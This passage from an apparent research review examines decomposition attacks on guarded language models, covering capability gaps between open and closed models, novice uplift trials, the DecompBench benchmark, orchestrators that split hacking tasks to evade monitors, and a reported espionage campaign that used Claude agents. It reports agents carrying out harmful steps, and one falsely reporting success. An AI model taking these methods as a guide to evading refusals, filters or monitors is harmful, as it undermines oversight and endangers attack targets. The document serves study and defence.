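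A Qwen3 model helped set the answer key, which may have raised Qwen3-235B's score. On the other hand, Brown and colleagues put less effort into tuning the attack for these larger models, so a better-tuned version might have shown more uplift.

Other tests from 2025 also found small gaps. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. The open model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and leading Chinese open models did about as well. On that test, an attacker who already had the open model would have gained very little by splitting tasks for the closed one.

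The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had previously been six to ten months. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models.

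Estimates of how far open models lag across all subjects vary. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, with a difference in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports twice that lag for one leading open model. The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train their models on the questions.

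If a current open model can do the hardest piece of a harmful task, a guarded model adds little. If only the newest guarded models can do that piece, splitting the task gives the attacker the missing ability roughly four to ten months before an open model does. A provider that blocked the attack would delay the attacker by about that long on that task, and each new guarded model would create another set of pieces that open models can't yet do.

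Guarded models may also be helping open ones catch up. In August 2026, The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of "distilling" Anthropic's technology, which means training a model on another model's outputs. This is an allegation, but Kaunismaa and colleagues' results show that training on harmless outputs can give a model abilities that matter for harmful tasks.

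A guarded model can still be useful to an attacker who has a matching open one. Brown and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose own computer produces one token a second, while the provider's computers run the same model a hundred times faster. A provider may also connect its model to tools and private data that the attacker doesn't have. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so well-resourced groups benefit most from them. Someone working alone on an ordinary computer has to use a much smaller model, and the small Qwen model in the biology test did little better than guessing until it had a guarded model's answers.

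## Whether attackers can find the pieces without being experts

A guarded model's answers help only an attacker who asks the right questions. Someone who hadn't thought to ask about electricity, shipping and skilled labour could have questioned the factory's chatbot for a week about the canteen and opening hours and still had four possible towns left.

A serious objection to the idea of mosaic and decomposition attacks is that an attacker has to know the structure of a task to ask the right harmless questions. Novices don't know what to ask, and people who do have usually studied the subject and can often work out the pieces themselves or look them up. If so, the only people who would benefit much are the narrow group who know enough to ask the questions but too little to answer them.

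Glukhov and colleagues concede much of this. They suggest that a user could learn the structure from the model itself, but they don't explain how that would work with a model that refuses to discuss malware.

### Four kinds of knowledge

The objection treats expertise as one thing that a person either has or lacks. But most difficult tasks take at least four kinds of knowledge:

- the plan, meaning which pieces the task needs and how they fit together (the structure);
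- the content of each piece;
- the ability to check whether the assembled result is right;
- hands-on skill, such as a steady hand or an eye for when something is going wrong.

A person can have any of these without the others. The cake recipe on a packet of flour provides both the plan and the content, but a beginner who follows it may still produce a flat cake, because the recipe can't show how the batter should feel. Anyone can easily check the result by tasting it.

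Someone who knows the plan for a project may still need a lot of help carrying it out. Any engineering textbook lists the stages of designing a bridge: survey the ground, choose a type of bridge, calculate the loads, and draw the parts. A layperson can copy out the list and still be unable to calculate a single load, while an experienced engineer can do every calculation but may need months. A model that does the calculations gives the layperson missing knowledge and saves the engineer time. However, the layperson would have trouble telling a wrong calculation from a right one, and a mistake may not show until a lorry drives across the bridge.

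A crossword's grid gives the solver a plan by showing which answers are needed and where they cross, so the hard part is finding the answers. The crossings also help the solver check them, since a wrong answer soon conflicts with the answers that cross it.

Sometimes the plan for combining the pieces is itself the secret. Suppose a bakery keeps the ingredients of its famous spice cake secret. Supermarkets sell every spice it might contain, and any chatbot will describe the flavour of each one. If the cake contains five of 30 possible spices, there are 142,506 possible combinations, and those descriptions don't help a rival baker choose among them.

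The number of cakes the rival must bake now depends heavily on how well they can check each one. If a taster can say only whether a cake matches the original, the rival must bake about 71,000 cakes on average to find the right one. If the taster can tell whether a single spice belongs in the mixture, 30 test cakes are enough. Similarly, someone can recover a missing plan by trial and error if they can check partial results, but not otherwise.

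The objection is therefore strong for tasks like the spice cake but weak for tasks like the bridge. Glukhov and colleagues' malware examples are closer to the bridge, because programmers generally know what parts such a program has. Even a user who could write all of the parts would save time by having a model do it.

### Getting the plan in pieces

An attacker who lacks the plan can also try to get it by asking permitted questions. The speculator could ask any general assistant what companies look for when choosing a factory site. The answer would include power, transport, labour, land and taxes, all of which are covered in school geography books, and no filter would block it. The speculator could then ask the factory's own chatbot about each item.

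Each step back from the plan takes less specialised knowledge, even though getting the plan this way seems to require another plan, and that one another. To ask how companies choose sites, the speculator only has to see that this company's secret is one case of an ordinary business decision. The attacker needs no further plan once a step requires only what they already know.

An attacker must at least know the goal, but stating it takes no expertise. Anyone can say that they want the name of the town. A guarded model would probably refuse to help plan an attack on a secret that the user has openly described, but an unguarded model wouldn't, and it may know how to divide up the problem even if it can't solve the parts. If it plans well enough, the attacker doesn't need to come up with a plan.

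This can fail in two ways. For the spice cake, no general question leads to the answer. Asking how bakers combine spices produces principles that every bakery knows, but the secret is the one mixture this bakery chose. In other cases the general answer is too broad. If the assistant lists 40 things that companies consider and only three distinguish the four towns, the speculator has to ask about all 40 or guess which ones matter. Asking about all 40 is easy when questions are free, but it leaves a longer trail in the account's records.

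### A weak model trained to split questions

Brown and colleagues tested whether an unguarded model can plan an attack in a subject it doesn't understand. For the 50 biology questions, they had the small model Qwen2.5-7B write the pieces, although it did little better than guessing when it answered the questions alone.

To improve the splitting, the team had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, divide 700 general-knowledge questions into three, six or twelve parts, and trained Qwen on the results. The questions were harmless, so an attacker could use a guarded model as the teacher without being refused. One question gave a passage about schools in Australia and asked which of four words best described the students in a computer class. Its parts asked what the students were doing, whether the missing word was about noise or mood, and which of the four words meant a low level of sound. The training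 took 40 minutes on eight high-end chips.

After this training, the attacker's score rose from 41.6% to 46.0% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the pieces, and from 52.0% to 68.8% when o3 did. It didn't rise when o3-mini answered them. Each score has a margin of about two percentage points, so chance could explain much of the gain with Claude but is unlikely to explain the gain with o3. The training may not account for all of the o3 gain, because the improved attack also asked more questions per task, which tends to raise accuracy by itself.

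The team also checked whether training had simply taught Qwen more biology. The trained model wrote the pieces and the untrained Qwen answered them, with no guarded model involved. With three to nine pieces per question, the pair scored between 29.6% and 32.4%. When the untrained Qwen did everything, it scored between 27.6% and 33.2%. Brown and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model to split questions better without making it more capable in general.

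The conclusion is plausible, but this check is weaker than it looks. The untrained Qwen had too little biology knowledge to answer a well-aimed question any better than a badly aimed one. So even if the trained model had learned some biology and used it to write sharper questions, the scores might have stayed just as low. Testing the trained model alone on the 50 questions would have been more direct. Still, 700 examples like the Australian-classroom one probably didn't teach it specialist biology.

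The bigger limitation is the multiple-choice format, as it was in the leakage tests with WMDP questions. The decomposer and the assembler were both given the four answer choices, and the decomposer's instructions suggested using them to write the pieces. The choices provided much of the plan and some of the checking, because any answer not among them had to be wrong.

The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to write useful questions about a subject it doesn't know when somebody has already narrowed the answer to four options. It doesn't measure how much harder this is without those options.

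Brown and colleagues suggest that an unguarded model can also stand in, though imperfectly, for a person without expert knowledge. A person can try things in a laboratory and watch a video, but may also misread an answer or give up. Trials with real novices are a better guide to what novices can do.

### Trials with novices

Four research teams published controlled trials in 2026 that compared novices who had AI help with novices who didn't. Two of the trials were in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had participants work in a laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026), while Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave theirs problems to solve on a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026).

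A team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked people to write plans for mass-casualty attacks, which nobody carried out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a cybersecurity trial that AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND.

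| Trial | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with almost no laboratory experience | Eight weeks of practical tasks that together model how to make a virus | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest | Just over 17% correct with AI and about 5% without |
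| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science | Written attack plans for four kinds of weapon | A clear improvement for one kind of weapon |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people, some novices and some with technical skills | Three hacking challenges with several stages each | Mostly no significant difference |

The 4.16-fold gain mentioned earlier, from the computer-based biology trial, is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. Ten participants, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had programming experience and typically did one long task, either with or without AI.

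These trials give different answers partly because they test different kinds of knowledge.

#### Help with getting started

The trials suggest that chatbots are fairly good at helping novices work out where to begin, which is the difficulty the expertise objection raises. In the RAND trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think the AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but the trial was so small that differences of this size may be due to chance.

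In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues described each task only by its goal. Participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Those with AI started more tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored, but they were no more likely to finish the whole sequence.

One task in the computer-based trial suggests that much of the AI's help lay in finding the plan. For a long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that described the central method. The group with AI scored 53% and the group without it 58%, which is no real difference. The team thinks this is because participants who had the paper only needed to read it, not search for the method. The result is only a hint, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions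 and the models refused some requests.

Gupta and colleagues also gave participants in the planning trial much of the plan, by choosing each person's weapon and target and setting out the stages the plan had to cover. This may be one reason AI added little for three of the four kinds of weapon.

Another reason is that the team set a demanding standard. Some participants planned without AI one day and revised their plans with it the next, others planned only without it, and the rest had it from the start. The team counted an improvement as material only if AI helped people both write and revise plans, and each gain had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range. Experts, who didn't know which plans had involved AI, rated between 19% and 69% of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level, depending on the weapon, but only the radiological plans met the standard. Amazon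 then gave the model more safety training and updated its content filter, and in a repeat test none of the gains reached the threshold.

#### Wrong answers that novices can't recognise

In the laboratory trial, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and 68.8% of people with AI succeeded at this, against 55.3% without. The difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but the AI group also finished about six days sooner. But for assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

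Refusals don't explain this, because the models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues suggest instead that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or decide what to ask next. Experts write the questions for most biology tests of AI in technical language, so the scores are weak evidence of what a beginner could get out of the same model.

The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The models alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. About 83% of the assisted novices tried to verify the models' answers, but checking is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject. When participants said they were completely certain, their answers were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without.

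In cybersecurity, noticing a model's mistakes also seems to take knowledge. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied people at an in-person hacking contest and found that flawed reasoning and broken code reduced their trust in AI, especially if they knew the field well.

"Capture the flag" contests also give participants immediate, reliable feedback, which real attackers often lack. The organisers hide a short piece of text inside a computer system, and whoever finds it submits it for points. The text is either right or wrong, so a novice knows at once whether an attempt has worked. Participants in the RAND trial had this feedback, but almost none of them completed the harder challenges. They probably lacked the information in the pieces or the skill to apply it.

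#### Hands-on skill

Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues think demonstrations may be better than text at teaching skills such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging their health by eye. Two in five participants with AI access never uploaded a photograph to get advice on what they were looking at.

But hands-on skill was a smaller barrier than specialists had expected. They had thought growing cells would be difficult to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. Few people completed the later tasks. DNA assembly stopped many of them, and it depended heavily on choosing the right fragments and materials, so knowing what to do was at least as difficult as doing it.

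#### How much a null result shows

The laboratory trial recorded nine complete successes among 153 people, four with AI and five without. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because successes were so rare, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A real benefit can go undetected in such a trial, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a task needs all four kinds of knowledge, and a novice has an 80% chance of finding the plan, a 30% chance of getting the content right, a 50% chance of catching mistakes and a 10% chance of having the manual skill. If these chances are independent, 1.2% of novices succeed. An AI that raises the chance of correct content to 90% triples the success rate to 3.6%. With 75 people in each group, about three would succeed with the AI and one without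 it, a difference that could easily be luck.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slightly lower chance of success and a doubling, but not a fivefold increase.

UK AISI has reported greater success among novices, which is more worrying for security. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts writing laboratory instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable set when they had AI as well as the internet. The institute's internal studies also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between the amount of use and success in growing cells, the only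 task with enough successes to test for one.

The two findings on heavier use may not conflict. The most determined participants may ask more questions and work harder, so heavy use could accompany success without causing it. AISI's novices may also have been better at getting useful answers than participants in the American laboratory trial, whose four hours of training covered the use of AI in general.

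The trials also disagree on who gains most. Aguirre and colleagues saw signs that novices gain more than skilled people. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports the opposite from a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box. Elite teams using AI agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as comparable human-only teams, while less skilled teams did worse with agents than without. Only 120 of the 1,078 teams used agents, and the organisers didn't assign agents at random, so the elite teams that used them may have been better to begin with.

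### Whether expertise still matters

The trials are consistent with at least three views. One is that expertise remains a barrier. The laboratory trial supports this view because mid-2025 models didn't substantially increase the number of novices who completed the whole sequence. In the hacking trial, technical participants and novices both failed the harder challenges, with or without AI. This view is compatible with models being good at answering questions, because it concerns what novices manage to do with the answers.

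Zhang and colleagues think the expertise barrier is shrinking. They argue that people with little experience can now do work that used to take years of training, such as designing experiments and fixing faulty procedures. On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. These were tests on a computer, though, and the team calls the effect on physical laboratory work an urgent open question.

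The most radical view is that the attacker's expertise hardly matters once a model does the splitting. Brown and colleagues' trained decomposer gives this view some support, and a second RAND study gives it much more. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, the same hacking challenges that had defeated people in the earlier trial, who had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Using models available in April 2026, the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a program got stuck. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a real attacker who also gave vague instructions and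 let the agents fill in the gaps.

For self-checking computer challenges, the radical view now looks close to correct. The agent planned the work, supplied the content and tested its own attempts, so the user needed little more than a goal. The same may not be true of laboratory work, where a novice gets no immediate sign that a step has gone wrong. The hacking challenges also had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues recommend testing against people who can notice an attack and respond, which would show whether an unskilled user can cope when the obvious approach stops working.

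In biology, the most useful test would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and novices who have had more practice using them. If many more novices assembled DNA correctly, better answers would have removed one of the main obstacles. If they still failed at the same rate despite having correct instructions, checking and manual skill would be the barriers that matter, and a filter that withheld the content would protect less than it appears to.

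Researchers could test how much of the difficulty lies in the plan by giving one group of novices only a written plan, another only AI, a third both, and a fourth neither. If the written plan helped as much as the AI did, the expertise objection would be right about what novices lack, and the important question would be how easily they could get the plan from a model. Repeating Brown and colleagues' test without the four answer options, and having experts mark the results, would help to answer that.

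None of the trials was designed to measure whether a novice can divide a forbidden request into permitted ones. The laboratory trial had no classifiers to get past, and few of the assisted novices in the computer-based trial had any trouble with the safeguards. The hacking trial came closest to measuring this. Half of the people with AI were refused at some point, and 40% of those needed at least three more attempts. A trial aimed at the expertise objection would record whether people who were refused reworded the request, gave up, or broke it into smaller questions, and how often the smaller questions got them what they wanted.

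## Agents that carry out the pieces

The novices in those trials had to read a chatbot's answers and then do the work themselves, whereas an agent can do much of it for them. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run programs, edit files, search databases and send messages. It chooses each step after checking the result of the last one.

A chatbot user has to copy answers out of separate sessions and combine them, but an agent can save its results in a file and build on them in later sessions. Suppose the factory company gives a contractor an office agent that can read planning files and edit a shared spreadsheet but must not reveal the chosen site. In one session, the contractor has the agent list the four towns in the spreadsheet with details of their power supply, ports and workforce. In the next, the agent deletes every town without enough power. Two more sessions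 remove the inland towns and those with too few welders, which leaves only Dunley. Each session starts without the text of the others, but the spreadsheet keeps their results.

With agents, the forbidden result can also be an action rather than text, such as deleting a log or making a false entry in a payroll database, and the agent's last reply may be only "done". But actions leave traces that answers don't. The AI provider has only fragments, while the company that owns the spreadsheet can find all four changes in its editing history.

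### Tasks designed to be split

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested how agents handle split tasks in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They released their benchmark, DecompBench, in June 2026 and revised it in October. It simulates an organisation's computer systems, including a database, a code store, file storage and a chat service.

The team listed 335 individually neutral actions an agent could take there, such as querying the database or posting a message. They then wrote 101 task outlines by hand. Each has a harmful goal and a graph whose boxes are steps and whose arrows show which steps need the results of others. A program filled the boxes with actions from the list, and language models removed implausible combinations and wrote each task up as an instruction. This produced 253 tasks in eight categories, which the team checked by hand. Nearly half involve financial crime or tampering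 with audit records.

Four criteria guided the design:

- the whole task is harmful;
- it takes several steps that depend on one another;
- each piece is harmless when judged alone, but together the pieces complete the task;
- a weak unguarded model can't complete the whole task, so an attacker has a reason to split it.

The pieces given to agents don't come from the graphs, because a neutral action can become an openly harmful instruction once it names a particular record. Kothamasu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o split each task, using only the task and a description of the systems. It produced 1,522 pieces, about six per task. Nobody had to plan each attack by hand, which weakens the expertise objection somewhat. But GPT-4o followed instructions written by researchers who understood what makes a model refuse, and an outsider would have had to discover how the systems were laid out.

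Three guard models, small classifiers of the kind used as filters, then classified each piece without the rest of its task and rated 96.5% to 97.3% of the pieces harmless. One person who reviewed 150 pieces agreed with each guard model at least 94% of the time. Each guard flagged between 41 and 53 pieces, so a filter built on any one of them would have interrupted at most about a fifth of the tasks. However, the guards received only the instructions, while an agent can also open the files left by earlier steps. Some pieces may therefore have seemed more harmless than they would to a careful reader of those files.

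Seven agents attempted every task in two forms. In the whole form, the agent received the harmful task as one request. In the split form, it received the pieces in order, and the researchers wiped its conversation history after each piece, so only changes to files, databases and accounts carried over.

An attack succeeded if it passed every checkpoint for its task. About three-quarters of the checkpoints used fixed rules, such as checking whether a certain row now existed in the database, and GPT-4o helped judge the others. Refusing any one piece counted as refusing the task.

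| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Succeeded, whole | Succeeded, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

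The figures for GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B are averages of three runs, and the others come from one run each.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused split tasks most often and succeeded less often than the smaller models from the same companies. Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the lower success to overthinking. Refusals explain only part of the difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused 11 percentage points more often than GPT-5-mini but had a success rate 20 points lower.

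Most failures on split tasks were mistakes. Depending on the agent, between 68% and 97% of failed attempts involved no refusal. Failed attempts could still do damage, since Claude Opus 5 passed 62% of all checkpoints while completing only 43% of the tasks. More than half of GPT-5-mini's failures began in the last third of the sequence. In one, the agent misread a reply from a simulated colleague and passed on the wrong value. Every later step used that value, and the agent reported success throughout. When pieces are joined through files, errors carry over along with results, and nobody can correct them along the way if the list of instructions is fixed.

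The team designed these tasks to split well, which probably makes splitting look more effective than it would be on an arbitrary harmful task. They also tested three agents on MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 tasks that weren't designed to be split. On those tasks, splitting cut GPT-5-mini's refusal rate from 46% to 24% and raised its success rate from 33% to 49%.

DecompBench also provides little evidence about uplift. To test the fourth criterion, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and its refusals removed, and it completed none of them. But an attacker could choose a much stronger open model, such as GLM-5.3, one of the seven agents in the test. GLM-5.3 completed seven of the roughly 26 whole tasks that it didn't refuse. The tasks it refused may have been harder, but an attacker who removed its refusals could probably complete some of them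 too, and could split the hardest tasks on a private computer with no provider monitoring the requests.

### A weak supervisor with strong workers

The pieces in DecompBench came in a fixed order. A program called an orchestrator can instead choose each piece after it has the results of the previous ones. It tracks the structure of the whole task and gives each worker agent one narrow job.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. A supervising model receives the full goal and starts workers that have fresh contexts and don't know the goal. The workers' results go into a database, where the supervisor can combine them, and a tool checks whether the task is finished. An attacker could run the supervisor privately and send each worker's job through a different account.

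The team tested the system on ten hard problems from Cybench, a collection of hacking-contest challenges. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of them alone. When it directed GPT-5.2 workers, it solved 36.7% if the system concealed the goal from them and 40% if it didn't, so concealment made little difference. The rate fell to 20% when the supervisor could start 20 workers instead of ten.

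As in Jones and colleagues' attacks, a weak unguarded model draws on a strong guarded one. Here the weak model mainly plans the work and combines the results. There were only ten problems, so the 40% success rate means four were solved. The benefit also disappears when the unguarded model is strong enough. GLM-5, an earlier open model in the same series as GLM-5.3, solved 90% of these problems both alone and with workers who didn't know the goal.

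Brown and colleagues also compared ways of splitting a problem within a single session, using 12 problems and three attempts at each. GPT-5.2's success rate was 44.4% when it received the whole problem. The rate was 27.8% when gpt-oss-120b split the problem into a fixed list of pieces for GPT-5.2, and 63.9% when gpt-oss-120b adapted each piece to the previous answer. DecompBench used fixed lists, so its success rates may understate what an attacker with an adaptive orchestrator could achieve.

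A second set of tests measured how easily a monitor could detect the attack. The monitor, a small model called GPT-4.1 mini, read one agent's context at a time and classified the agent's work as hacking or ordinary software development. At modest false-positive rates, it caught nearly every attack that split the task within one context, but only about 20% of the distributed ones. The distributed attack also typically completed at least twice as many actions before the monitor flagged it. Single-context attacks were usually still gaining access when the monitor caught them, while the distributed attack could carry out nearly the whole break-in before it was flagged.

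The 20% figure depends on how the team counted. In a later simulation, they mixed attacks with ten times as many harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor stopped any of its requests. By that measure, the same single-context monitor caught 75% of the distributed attacks while interrupting 2.7% of harmless conversations. An attack with many workers gives a monitor many chances to notice something, but stopping one worker doesn't necessarily stop the attack if the others use different accounts and nothing connects them. The team therefore went on to build a monitor that compares accounts. A stronger monitor model might also have caught more.

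### When the system does the splitting

Ordinary products also include orchestrators. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both delegate work to other agents by default, according to *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026). Such a system may therefore split a single request into pieces without the user asking it to.

*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied how this could defeat safeguards inside a company. An employee with ordinary access sends a single businesslike request. The orchestrator turns it into a three-step plan, with a different agent for each step, and a filter checks each step separately. In one finance scenario, the steps were routine office work, but together they would have published customers' personal details to an outside service without the approval company policy required.

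The employee doesn't need to know how to divide the task, because the orchestrator does that. Someone who had never read the data policy could send the same request without bad intentions and cause the same breach, so the result is a clearer sign of a problem than the motive.

The team tested 14 scenarios in finance, information security and human resources. With OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b as the orchestrator, the plan broke policy in ten scenarios (71%) although every step had passed the filters. A weaker orchestrator, Llama 3.1 8B, produced such plans in only 36% of scenarios, partly because it often failed to produce a usable plan. Ahad and colleagues infer that better planning models will make the problem worse. However, two models are weak evidence for a trend, and a better planner might also be better at noticing the policy.

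Fourteen scenarios are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of such requests, the true rate could be between about 45% and 88%. They weren't a random sample, because the team had a model generate requests and selected those most likely to pass the filters and divide neatly into pieces.

Ahad and colleagues propose having a second model check the complete plan against the company's policy before any agent starts work. This model flagged all ten confirmed attacks and none of eight harmless plans. But a plan counted as a confirmed attack only if this model flagged it, so it couldn't have missed one. Of all 14 candidate attack plans, it flagged ten and rated four uncertain. Eight harmless plans are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 30%.

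A simpler check provides better evidence, because it wasn't part of the definition. It applies fixed rules about data movement, such as whether a plan retrieves more records than it needs or sends them outside the company. These rules flagged nine of the ten confirmed attacks, three of the other four plans and none of the harmless ones.

The team claims more than its results support when it argues that no improvement to filters that check one step at a time could close the gap. The two filters that decided whether a step passed were general content-moderation tools, which don't check a company's rules on data. When a language model looked for policy violations in individual steps, it found them in all 14 scenarios, and the team accepts that the violations weren't entirely invisible at that level. These scenarios mostly show that the wrong kind of filter misses a policy violation, whereas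 a true mosaic piece would get past even a good filter.

### How splitting weakens an agent's own judgement

A larger study, *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), tested why a model that would refuse a task alone might carry out its steps for an orchestrator. It used 300 computer tasks with harmless instructions that led to harm during the work, for example because a web page was a scam. Working alone, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of the tasks. When it operated the computer under a GPT-5 orchestrator, it did so on 92.7%.

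Ding and colleagues then took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but never under the orchestrator. Sonnet did harm on 27.9% of them when given the original instructions again, and on 79.1% when given the orchestrator's complete list of steps in one prompt. This selection exaggerates the difference, but the result is still informative because Sonnet had every step in its context. Ding and colleagues also asked Sonnet to work out the original instruction from the list and a screenshot. Its reconstructed instructions led to harm on 86.1% of the tasks, so reconstructing the instruction didn't restore its caution.

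The size of the pieces also affected how often the orchestrator refused. Of 80 tasks, GPT-5 refused five when it had to hand out the work in very small steps and 15 when it handed over the whole job at once. Planning the whole job probably made the risk easier to recognise.

These users weren't attackers. Delegation also doesn't always make agents less safe. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 openly harmful tasks, first alone and then as pairs in which one copy could delegate to another. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 30.6% of the tasks alone and 77.6% with delegation. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell from 20.4% to 4.1%, because the delegating copy refused most tasks before passing anything to the other.

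Some of the increases are hard to interpret. The delegating models were under pressure to finish, while the models working alone were not. Removing that pressure cut DeepSeek's rate to 46.9%. GPT-5's rate rose from 22.4% to 36.7%, but the delegating copy had usually rewritten the task to remove the harmful part, and a worker that completed the rewritten instruction still counted as carrying it out in full. Some of GPT-5's apparent increase in harm may therefore reflect harmless work. DeepSeek's increase is more convincing because its delegating copy passed on the harmful intent in 65% of tasks.

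### From the sandbox to a real operation

All these tests took place in sandboxes, isolated systems where an agent can't damage anything outside. Ahad and colleagues only simulated the agents with prompts, and they say that tests on working systems remain to be done.

DecompBench is most realistic when the attacker is an insider, who already has access to the organisation's systems. Changing a record in a test database takes much the same commands as changing one in a real database, and a fixed rule can confirm that the change happened. The benchmark doesn't show whether an accountant would question the false record, or whether the real system would require a second person's approval.

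Contest challenges are further from a real break-in because they give immediate feedback and have no defenders. In a real network, a worker may return a password that no longer works, and the supervisor has to try it to find out, which may alert somebody. Defenders can also close accounts or change the system during the attack, so results in the shared database go out of date.

Other limits of the tests may make the agents look less capable than they would be in practice. The attackers in DecompBench had one fixed plan for each task and could not rephrase a refused piece, while a real attacker could keep trying for weeks. Brown and colleagues' workers ran on GPT-5.2, which is no longer among the strongest models.

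For these reasons, the success rates don't reliably predict how often real attacks would work. The findings about filters apply better to real attacks, since a filter that reads one session lacks the same information whether the agent is working in a sandbox or a real company. Evidence about real targets has to come from investigations, such as Anthropic's account of a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used an orchestrator to divide the work among Claude sessions.

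## Split tasks in reported cases of misuse

The 2025 espionage campaign is the best-documented case of attackers splitting their work among AI agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of break-ins.

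The operators chose the targets. Their software then had Claude divide each attack into technical tasks for other Claude agents, and each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software tracked the attack and combined the results from many sessions. Anthropic estimates that people did 10 to 20% of the work, mostly approving the move from one stage to the next.

### Splitting or lying

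Anthropic gives two reasons why Claude cooperated. The small tasks hid the purpose of the attack, and the operators pretended to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms testing a client's defences, a role-play that Anthropic calls "the key".

The lie that the work was authorized testing probably mattered more than the splitting of tasks. In one of the company's examples, Claude logged in to a victim's database with stolen credentials, then spent two to six hours copying the contents and ranking them by intelligence value. That work would look harmful however it was divided, but a client's permission might make it look legitimate, because hired testers also break into systems. Claude also did some of the dividing, and an agent that plans a break-in step by step has more than one innocent fragment in its context.

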